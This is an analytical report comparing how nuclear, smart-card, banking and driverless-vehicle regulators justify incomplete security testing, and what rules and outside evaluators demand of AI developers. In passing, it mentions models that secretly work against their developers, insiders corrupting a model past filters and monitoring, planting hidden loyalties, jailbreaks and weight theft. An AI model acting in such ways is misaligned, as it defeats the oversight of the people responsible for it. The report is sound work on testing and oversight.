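In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to the NRC's decision not to require plant guards to defend against aircraft attacks. The majority compared an airliner to a missile, because guards would have no surviving attackers to fight after the impact. It held that relying on other agencies to deal with a risk isn't the same as ignoring it, and found no evidence that cost had determined the level of protection. The judges were deciding only whether the NRC had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, which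 is a much easier test to pass than whether it had chosen the right threat. They quoted an earlier court's description of the NRC's view on aircraft as a considered conclusion, "right or wrong".

Judge Sidney Thomas agreed that the NRC could use the private-force standard but dissented on aircraft. Several studies in the record, some commissioned by the NRC, had warned that a crash could cause serious damage. The NRC hadn't rebutted or even mentioned them, and it hadn't shown the judges the newer studies it relied on. Thomas also asked why the NRC considered barriers essential against truck bombs but wouldn't consider them against planes.

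The dissent is persuasive about the evidence. The NRC could reasonably leave stopping a hijacked plane to the military, but it also made a factual claim, that a crash would probably do little harm, which nobody outside the government could check. A month before the ruling, the NRC had published a rule requiring designers of new reactors to show that the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact after an airliner crash. The rule didn't apply to existing reactors.

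### Eight losses in about 336 attacks

Holt and Andrews (2010), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a report for Congress, give the results of the programme that the NRC introduced in late 2004. It carried out 112 inspections through 2009, typically with three mock attacks each. In eight of the attacks, the attackers destroyed a complete target set. That gives a failure rate of about 2.4%:

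8 / (112 × 3) = 8 / 336 ≈ 0.024

This isn't an estimate of the chance that a real attack would succeed. The plants knew when the mock attackers were coming. They get notice for safety and so that they can arrange for two sets of guards, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Guards surprised on an ordinary night might do worse. But the inspectors also aimed at suspected weak points, so a real attacker who knew less about the plant might have less success than they did. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out.

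Plants promptly added security measures after losing a target set, so the 2.4% figure partly reflects defences that have since been strengthened. The mock attackers were not supposed to exceed the design basis threat, so the figure provides no evidence about larger attacks. It also leaves out how often terrorists attack nuclear plants, which is needed to calculate the overall risk.

Individual plants may also differ greatly from the average. The United States had 65 nuclear plant sites at the time. If the eight losses happened at eight different sites, about one site in eight lost a target set in five years. An attacker who could identify the weak sites would have much better odds than 2.4%.

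A few exercises provide very little statistical evidence about any single plant. Even if the exercises were random samples of possible attacks, two without a loss would give a 95% upper bound of 78% on the attackers' chance of success. The exercises are much more useful for finding weaknesses. In its 2026 background paper, the NRC said that even after many previous inspections, the exercises still reveal problems that inspectors can't easily see in a plant's written plans. For example, watching guards in action led inspectors to suggest ways to avoid friendly fire.

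More recent results are similar. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises and judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. One fewer ineffective exercise would have halved the 6% failure rate. From 2018 to 2025 there were eight ineffective exercises, and never more than two in a year.

The NRC gave all eight its lowest rating, "very low" security significance. That is a strange rating for an exercise in which the attackers destroyed everything they needed to cause serious damage. It may make sense for guiding enforcement, since nobody was hurt and the plant has to correct the problem. But someone who read only the totals by severity could miss the most important failures.

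### How much say the industry should have

Before September 2001, the NRC tested each plant only about once every eight years. Its backgrounder says the mock attackers often included guards from the plant itself, guards from other plants and state police team members, which made the tests inconsistent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* says instead that the NRC provided the attackers, with help from experienced special forces contractors. The older design basis threat for sabotage was also weaker, and didn't explicitly require plants to defend against several groups at once.

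According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised the NRC, the agency had to reinstate the old programme after dissenters took their concerns to the press. The industry then proposed to test itself. Under NEI's 2000 draft plan, plants would write their own scenarios and run their own exercises, and the NRC would observe one every three years. The mock attackers wouldn't need their full capabilities in every drill, as long as the drills together covered all of those capabilities over three years.

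The NRC suspended its exercises after the 2001 attacks, because guards were already on the highest alert, and resumed them in February 2003. The redesigned programme tested each plant every three years, using attackers trained to an NRC standard, but the industry kept a large role. NEI manages one of the two teams of mock attackers, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. The NRC says its inspectors and special forces advisers watch the teams for conflicts of interest. These observers should notice attackers who obviously aren't trying, but would find it harder to notice a team that never proposed its best idea.

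The industry's influence on the assumed threat matters even more, because a plant can pass an otherwise tough exercise if the assumed attacker is too weak. In a 2006 report that Holt and Andrews cite, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the NRC's process for setting the threat generally logical but said it should be improved. The GAO criticised NRC staff for seeking the industry's views on a draft, which created at least the appearance that the industry had influenced an assessment of what terrorists could do. It also wanted the commissioners to have explicit criteria for what a private guard force could be expected to defeat.

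The NRC answered similar complaints in its 2007 rule. It said it had shared secret drafts with NEI because plants needed to prepare for the new threat, and that it hadn't taken any private comments on the rule into account. It had also shared the drafts with two states that had clearance. It said that detailed criteria would unduly restrict its judgement.

The first answer is reasonable, since a plant can't prepare for a threat it isn't allowed to know about. The second is much weaker because, without criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the NRC left out a weapon because terrorists are unlikely to have it or because it would be expensive for plants to defend against. Critics cited by Holt and Andrews say the threat omits rocket-propelled grenades, which terrorists do use. In January 2009, NRC staff proposed giving the attackers more capabilities, but the commissioners split 2–2 and the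 proposal failed.

### The 2026 changes

In May 2025, an executive order required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. That July, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) asked the NRC to stop running mock attacks altogether. In September, NEI said it could accept a compromise in which the NRC set the main features of each scenario and the plant filled in the details.

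The NRC staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (February 2026) proposed something close to the compromise. The NRC would choose the target sets, the routes of attack and the features of the design basis threat to test. Plants could then choose to write the scenario themselves, subject to the NRC's approval. The staff also wanted to stop labeling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", because the labels led plants to treat exercises as contests and argue over the scenarios. An ineffective exercise would no longer be a violation in itself, but the plant would still have to correct the problems it revealed.

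The NRC's staff recommended two exercises per inspection. The agency had just moved to one exercise, plus closer observation of an exercise run by the plant. The staff said a single exercise may end quickly, involve only a few of the guards or test one narrow line of attack.

In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2 April 2026), the commissioners approved most of the paper but kept the single exercise. They went further than the staff had asked by deciding that, after the current three-year cycle, the NRC will stop running exercises and instead observe one that the plant runs.

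| | 2004 to 2025 | 2026 to 2028 | After 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-run exercises per inspection | Usually three, later two | One | None |
| Who writes the scenario | NRC | Plant, if it wants to, with NRC approval | Plant |
| How the NRC describes the outcome | Effective or ineffective, with categories in between | Weaknesses to correct | Weaknesses to correct |

The staff paper also announced two changes that didn't need the commissioners' approval. The NRC will stop acting out some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow openings in a security boundary, and will assess them in other ways. It also plans to score each scenario's difficulty and limit how many features of the design basis threat the attackers can use at once. The industry is developing the scoring system, and the NRC will review it.

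The staff acknowledged that a cap could create a "perception" that exercises don't test the full threat. That perception would be accurate for any single exercise. If the threat had ten features and each exercise could include only four, covering every feature once would take at least three exercises, or nine years at one exercise every three years. Covering every pair of features together would take at least nine exercises, or 27 years. Plants also run their own exercises every year, which could fill the gap if someone tracked what they covered.

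Realism is a better justification for the cap than convenience. An exercise with every weapon and tactic at once may be less realistic than a simpler one, and the many simulations and pauses it requires can make the result meaningless. The staff compared the plan with a similar system that the Department of Energy uses. But a capped exercise is no longer the hardest case, so the NRC can't use a pass in the same way to argue that the plant would defeat every attacker within the threat.

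The loss of independence after 2028 seems more serious. The NRC lists three protections against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standardised laser equipment and scenarios written by its own inspectors. It says in the same paper that none of these applies when it observes a plant's own exercise. By law, the NRC "shall conduct" evaluations that include mock attacks at least every three years, so it will presumably have to argue that watching a plant conduct one is enough.

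Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) described the decision as a phase-out of NRC-led drills. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticised it as a retreat from a programme Congress ordered after the 2001 attacks. The NRC replies that the revised process makes better use of the plants' resources and that the agency keeps the authority to review and approve scenarios.

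The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if security got worse. But the NRC will no longer formally judge whether each plant won or lost its exercise, so its yearly count of ineffective exercises will end. A decline may therefore be harder to notice just as the plants take over the testing.

### What an AI developer could copy

The most useful practice to copy is that the regulator, not the company, chooses the attacker. The NRC also publishes an outline of the threat while keeping the details secret, so outsiders can at least argue about what is missing. An AI developer that said only that it was secure against "sophisticated attackers" would give the public less information than the 2007 rule does.

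Target sets are harder to apply to AI developers. Saboteurs at a nuclear plant have to destroy everything in a set, so each backup makes their job harder, whereas a thief who wants a model's weights needs only one copy. If an attacker has an independent 50% chance of reaching each of six components or copies, the chance of destroying all six components is 1.6%, while the chance of stealing at least one copy is 98.4%. An exercise in which the attackers reached five of the six would be marginal at a nuclear plant, but at an AI company it would mean the weights had been stolen.

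The idea fits tampering better. Someone who wants to corrupt a model unnoticed may have to get past data filters, code review and monitoring. A developer could treat these three as a target set and test whether one team can defeat them all.

An AI company also changes much faster than a power plant. Pumps and concrete walls usually stay where they are between inspections, so a three-year-old test result may still be informative. OpenAI's repairs before the Hugging Face break-in held for only a couple of days, so a test of them would have been out of date almost immediately.

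Armed attackers at a plant are also easy to notice, and the guards mainly have to stop or delay them until help arrives. Someone stealing files over a computer network may go unnoticed for months, as Linwei Ding did at Google. Developers trying to prevent misuse of a released model have no fixed place to defend, and one customer's jailbreak can spread to thousands of others.

AI developers could borrow the NRC's argument that the strongest attackers are the government's responsibility, but a particular agency would have to accept the job and be able to do it. The NRC could name the military commands and aviation agencies it was relying on, and it had rehearsed an aircraft attack with some of them. It also argued that plant staff would have time to limit the damage after a crash. An AI developer, however, cannot recover a model's weights once a thief has copied them.

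## How do security and vehicle certifiers justify incomplete tests?

Security and vehicle certifiers all issue certificates or approvals after incomplete tests, but they justify the gaps in different ways. In the United States, the nuclear regulator decides how strong an attacker a power plant must defeat. The maker of a smart card or firewall usually has more say, because it can state how strong an attacker its product can withstand and have a laboratory check that claim. European bank supervisors want a bank tested against the criminals and states most likely to attack it, while vehicle authorities want evidence about the situations a driverless car will plausibly meet.

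### Products that resist attackers of a stated strength

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Its evaluators follow the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The developer first writes a "security target", which lists the threats the product should withstand and the level of testing it should undergo. The evaluator then checks the developer's evidence and attacks the product.

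Checking all the evidence would take too long, so the manual allows sampling, in which the evaluator examines part of the evidence and assumes that the rest is similar. The evaluator should pick the sample to cover different components, interfaces, development sites and types of hardware, not at random, and must always justify its size and make-up. Ideally, somebody other than the evaluator makes the selection, and the developer doesn't learn exactly what is in the sample beforehand.

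An evaluator who deliberately chooses what to test won't leave out a small site or an unusual component by chance. But as with suspicion testing, finding no problems doesn't justify claiming any particular failure rate.

According to the manual, sampling is reliable only when the evidence is fairly uniform, for instance because one well-defined process produced it. If the evaluator finds an error that looks systematic, the developer should fix it and the evaluator should take an entirely new sample. If fixing every error in the sample doesn't restore enough confidence, the evaluator has to examine more of the evidence or stop relying on samples. OpenAI was less strict in July 2026, when it repaired the known weaknesses in its package store and resumed cybersecurity tests the next day.

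These sampling rules apply to evidence the developer supplies, such as its own test results. To choose attacks, evaluators instead search public reports of weaknesses and consider five general kinds of attack: bypassing a security function, tampering with it, defeating it directly (for example, by guessing a password), monitoring the product for leaked information, and exploiting misuse or bad configuration. At the two highest levels of testing, they must also plan the search in advance and work through all the design evidence. The result is a covering set and, as with any such set, its categories may omit something.

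### Working out a score

Common Criteria limits which attacks count by scoring how much each one requires of the attacker. This score, called "attack potential", is the sum of points for five factors. The attack below is invented, but the point values come from the Common Criteria manual.

| Factor | Range of points | What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for a day, up to 19 for more than six months | One month | 4 |
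| Expertise | 0 for a layman, up to 8 for experts in several fields | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, up to 11 for closely guarded secrets | Documents shared under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, up to 10 for access that is difficult to get | Access for a few weeks | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment, up to 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment | Specialised equipment that the attacker can buy | 4 |
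| **Total** | | | **21** |

A total of 20 to 24 points makes this a "high" attack. If it works against a product whose developer claims the top level of resistance, the product fails, because it must withstand high attacks to qualify for that level. The developer could still get a certificate one level down, where the product only has to withstand "moderate" attacks, which score 14 to 19 points.

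If the attack took three months instead of one, the total would rise to 27, which counts as "beyond high", and the weakness would no longer prevent certification at any level. It would become a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that only attackers above the stated level should be able to exploit. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that evaluators don't have to test whether potential weaknesses beyond the required level are exploitable.

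The certificate therefore means that the evaluators found no workable attack at or below a certain score. The product may still have weaknesses, and the certificate doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. The manual discusses attackers' motivation but describes it as hard to turn into a probability except at the extremes.

Evaluators don't have to carry out every attack, because they can sometimes calculate what it would take. In the manual's own example, users choose a code of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no simple sequences. In the worst case everybody chooses four digits, which leaves 5,026 possible codes. The terminal's locking feature limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so finding a code takes about 42 hours on average:

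(5,026 / 2) / 60 ≈ 42

A layman with standard equipment could carry out this attack within days. The manual gives it one point, which is below even the "basic" level. The evaluator has in effect assessed every possible code without typing one. This works because the set of codes is known and each guess is equally likely to succeed, neither of which is true of jailbreaks.

Adding up points also lets certifiers rank attacks that otherwise have little in common, but the total can hide how easy an attack is for some people. For example, an attack scores 27 if it needs closely guarded secrets (11 points), an expert (6), two weeks (2), a few weeks' access (4) and specialised equipment (4), so it doesn't count against the product. For an employee who already knows the secrets, the same attack would score only 16, which would make it a moderate attack. A developer that used such a score to argue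 that its model weights were secure could overlook the threat from its own engineers.

Scores also go out of date. If an AI agent let a layman carry out the three-month attack in a day, the points for time and expertise would fall to zero and those for opportunity to one, reducing the total from 27 to 8. The weakness would go from "beyond high" to "basic" without any change to the product. The manual covers part of this problem. It notes that freely available tools can let people with little expertise carry out attacks, and its rules for products built from certified components require evaluators to re-examine an old weakness if new technology has made it much easier to exploit.

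Common Criteria states that its point values aren't mathematically proven and may need adjusting for different technologies. Specialists have adjusted the method for some products. For example, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) adapts it using experience from past evaluations and advice from industry. AI evaluators could produce a similar table of point values, but they have much less experience to base it on, and the effort that attacks take is changing quickly.

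### Three attacks on a particular bank

A certified smart card is one of many identical products, but each bank has its own systems, staff and attackers. European supervisors therefore require a test designed for the individual bank. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms that authorities select must undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed requirements and follows TIBER-EU, a testing method that the European Central Bank (ECB) maintains. Only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, as the ECB (2025) notes in a guide for large banks.

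The bank and its supervisor first agree on which critical functions to test, such as payments or deposits. An outside intelligence firm then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software and revealing social media posts by staff, and examines the political and economic situation. It uses these findings to propose scenarios, each imitating a particular attacker or type of attacker.

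The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) calls for a longlist of at least six scenarios that together target every function in the test. The intelligence firm also has to explain why it excluded other attackers. A senior member of the bank's staff then selects at least three scenarios, with input from the supervisor and the testers, and the supervisor has to approve the report that contains them.

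Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), at least one scenario must threaten the availability of a service, at least one the integrity of data and at least one the confidentiality of information. At most one scenario may depart from current threat intelligence, for instance to try an attack that nobody has used yet. The rest should reflect what is "realistic rather than theoretically possible".

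The case for stopping at three is that a few thorough attacks imitating the bank's most likely enemies will reveal more than many shallow ones. That seems right for finding weaknesses. The active attack lasts at least twelve weeks, six times as long as the longest AI red-teaming exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. The testers attack live systems and try to reach agreed targets, called "flags", such as a payment system. The bank's defenders don't know the test is happening.

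But three scenarios can't represent all the attacks a bank faces. The scenarios selected don't have to target every function included in the test. Testing three of six scenarios in one cycle and the other three in the next would take a bank years, and the intelligence behind the later scenarios would be out of date. The choice also depends partly on what testers think is feasible, which could count against scenarios with the strongest attackers.

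The testers are also much weaker than some of the attackers they imitate. An external team must include a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years' each. Three people working for twelve weeks put in about 0.7 person-years, while RAND's OC4 attackers can put in 100. The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits. To compensate, the bank being tested can give stuck testers a "leg-up", such as a login or a description of a system, but the ECB advises against handing them a flag or switching off security controls.

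After the test, the bank's defenders and the testers replay the attack together, and the bank sends its supervisor a summary and a plan for fixing the problems. The supervisor then issues an attestation. The template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) has the supervisor confirm that "the test was conducted in accordance with the requirements" and list the dates, the length of the attack, the functions tested and the documents it examined. The attestation doesn't state whether the bank is secure, or even whether the testers succeeded.

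A bank whose testers reached every flag could therefore receive the same attestation as one whose testers reached none. The attestation is nearly useless to a customer comparing banks, but a supervisor could not honestly certify more after three scenarios. The ECB also says that a test has no "pass or fail" result, which gives a bank less reason to choose easy scenarios. The American nuclear regulator's staff wanted to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective" for a similar reason. European supervisors still get a detailed account of what went wrong, which an AI developer's customers and regulators often don't.

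### Foreseeable traffic

Vehicle authorities have a simpler threat to deal with, since most road users are trying to avoid a crash. Even so, they can't establish that a driverless car is safe through road testing alone. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock (2016) published *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study. They calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on an attack's success rate after a run of failed attempts.

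A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. They called for new testing methods and adaptable regulations.

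One answer is to test difficult situations directly instead of waiting for them to occur. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, originally covered systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h. It requires that these systems not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide which collisions are preventable, its guidance models a competent and careful human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to assess a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. A collision that this driver couldn't avoid doesn't count as preventable.

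The regulation also sets some limits by formula. When a slower car cuts in, the system has to avoid a collision if the time until impact, at the moment the other car enters the lane, is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first part allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes take full effect. If the difference is 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h), the limit is 1.35 seconds, or a gap of 16.2 metres. The system also needs to have been able to see the other car moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds.

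This rule covers a range of speeds and gaps, and engineers have good reason to test close to its limit. If a car can stop in time with a gap of 17 metres, it can probably also stop with one of 30 metres in otherwise identical conditions. Braking has the continuity that Littlewood and Strigini found lacking in software, but the software that recognises the other car may lack it. A car could handle a difficult cut-in by a blue van and then fail to detect a white one against a bright sky.

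ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, provides a more general framework for choosing scenarios on motorways. It groups difficulties by whether they affect how the system perceives the road, how it responds to surrounding traffic or how it controls the vehicle. Engineers then use traffic data to help decide which combinations are reasonably foreseeable. For example, if nearly all drivers who cut in leave a gap of at least a certain length, a test can concentrate on gaps of that length or longer.

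The newest rules depend less on any fixed set of tests. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as No. 185, covering vehicles from cars to buses and lorries. The forum adopted a parallel global technical regulation at the same session. Both regulations still use the competent and careful driver as a yardstick.

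Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present the results in a safety case, according to the summary of the technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They also need a safety management system and must keep monitoring and reporting problems after vehicles go into use. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on these measures than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also says the technical regulation doesn't prescribe a single measure of performance.

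The manufacturer therefore does much of the scenario selection, and the authority judges whether the choice and the evidence are good enough. The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles also require documents showing that a system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios" and throughout its lifetime. What these documents must cover depends heavily on who decides which scenarios are relevant. In November 2026, the UN forum was due to consider guidance on evidence and the structure of safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

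Approval doesn't mean that a system can handle every situation. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the new rules as a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology". Monitoring after approval is supposed to reveal situations that the tests missed, which can then become new test scenarios.

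AI developers can't simply copy this argument, because it relies on nobody searching for weaknesses. Suppose an unusual combination of glare, rain and a badly parked lorry makes a car brake too late, and occurs once in 100 million miles. A fleet that drives a billion miles a year will meet it about ten times a year. Other drivers won't study the car to find this combination, or deliberately recreate it after causing it by chance, so its rarity limits the harm.

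An attacker could use the equivalent weakness in an AI model on every attempt, so "reasonably foreseeable" is a much weaker limit in security. The same would be true for cars if people started trying to make them crash. The comparison with cars works better for accidental misuse, such as an employee pasting secret documents into the wrong chatbot.

Vehicle failures are also easier to monitor than failures of AI safeguards, because a serious crash leaves damage and usually witnesses, while a successful jailbreak may look like an ordinary conversation. An AI developer that plans to learn from failures after release first has to be able to detect them.

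### Certificates for AI agents

The AI industry has begun to develop its own certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, certifies how an organisation manages its AI systems, but not that a particular model withstood a particular set of attacks.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. Companies seeking the certificate must define a taxonomy of risks and have third parties test their agents at least every three months. The tests cover problems such as jailbreaks, harmful answers, invented facts and unsafe tool use.

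This is a covering set that testers renew regularly. Quarterly testing suits AI agents much better than testing every three years, but three months is still a long time for a system that may change every week. The taxonomy, like any list of categories, can omit a harm. The standard also focuses on agents that businesses sell or use, so a certificate for a customer-service agent is little evidence that the underlying model's weights are secure.

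An insurer has a good reason to choose realistic tests, because it loses money if the agents it certifies cause expensive accidents. That incentive is strongest for frequent, moderate losses, such as bad refunds or leaked customer records, and weaker for catastrophes, where the damage could far exceed the policy's payout. The insurer also earns more if more customers qualify, so outsiders would have more reason to trust the certificate if they could see how many agents failed.

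### The justifications compared

| Scheme | Who chooses the scenarios | Why the set is supposed to be enough | What a pass or certificate leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Evaluators, up to a level the developer claims | Evaluators found no workable attack within the stated level | Attacks above that level, and how likely an attack is |
| Threat-led bank tests | The bank, from an outside firm's proposals and with the supervisor's approval | The scenarios imitate the attackers most likely to target that bank | Whether the bank is secure, since the attestation covers only how the test was run |
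| Driverless vehicles | Mostly the manufacturer, with review by the authority | The scenarios cover foreseeable traffic, a careful driver sets the standard, and monitoring continues after approval | Unforeseen situations and deliberate attempts to cause a crash |
| AIUC-1 | Third-party testers, guided by a taxonomy of risks | The tests cover the listed risks and recur every three months | Unlisted risks, and changes between tests |
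| US nuclear exercises, until 2025 | The regulator's inspectors | The attacker is the strongest that private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat | Larger attacks and aircraft, which the regulator leaves mainly to the government |

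## What should an AI developer have to show when only some attacks were tested?

Nuclear plants, banks and carmakers each have an authority that reviews which tests they run. Rules for AI developers have been introduced since 2025, but they leave the choice of scenarios almost entirely to the companies.

### What the present rules require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, sets out one way for makers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that choose to sign commit to developing "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each large-scale risk they identify, and the number and detail of these scenarios must also be appropriate. The measure containing this commitment gives no method for choosing the scenarios. Another measure requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, including some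 open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and lists red-teaming as one of several suitable methods.

The Code is more explicit about insiders. Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its security measures should stop, including "insider threats". The signatory still decides which insiders to consider and how capable to assume they are.

Signatories also need independent outside evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions: the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

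Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its view of the risks and describes foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling makes it harder for the company to show only flattering examples. But the samples come from tests the company chose to run, so they can't reveal a scenario it left out.

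California's SB 53 is binding but requires less. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the law's text, which puts most duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, and securing unreleased weights against theft or tampering by "internal or external parties". The list doesn't include red-teaming or the choice of scenarios.

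An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly. The enacted law doesn't require audits, but a developer must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a new model. Going by the text, a developer could comply by reporting that none were involved.

Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its own framework and can't make materially misleading statements about doing so. If a developer put a rule for choosing scenarios into its framework, it would have a legal duty to follow that rule, but it doesn't have to include one.

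The third set of duties comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems. None of the layers deals specifically with malicious staff.

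The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. It is also voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcement (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The first auditors may therefore arrive a month before there are definite standards to audit against. The accord also sets no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

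### Who chooses the evaluators and what they examine

Because the rules cover so little about scenarios, a lot depends on the outsiders who check them. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new arrangements in autumn 2026.

Anthropic went first. On 15 October it gave six METR employees desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Both that article and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* report that METR can publish without approval. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover.

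Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators who own no stake in the company and don't depend on it financially. METR's team also must not share its work with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and its statement that the work supports its commitments under the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the detailed terms.

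| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with access like that of risk staff | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | More limited | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
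| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and staff | No public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

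OpenAI's terms for Apollo are better than those of its summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research. In the pilot, the two evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't say what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

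Critics wanted much more. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes", that only two seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the teams as well. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

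OpenAI answered that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It may be literally true that no such standards existed, but related ones did. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions STREAM, which covers what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. These are the subjects the critics were complaining about in AEF-1's case. Anthropic had also given METR broader access a month earlier without waiting for a standard.

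A narrow scope can be reasonable for a first project, but a company that agrees the scope also decides which failures an outsider can find. OpenAI's first four engagements concentrate on models that misbehave during training and internal use. They don't cover whether a thief could steal the weights, a customer could get help with a weapon, or an employee could plant a secret loyalty in a model. Transluce's project is the closest to an audit of scenario selection, because it examines what a set of tests fails to cover, but it is limited to alignment.

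### Proposals for a common standard

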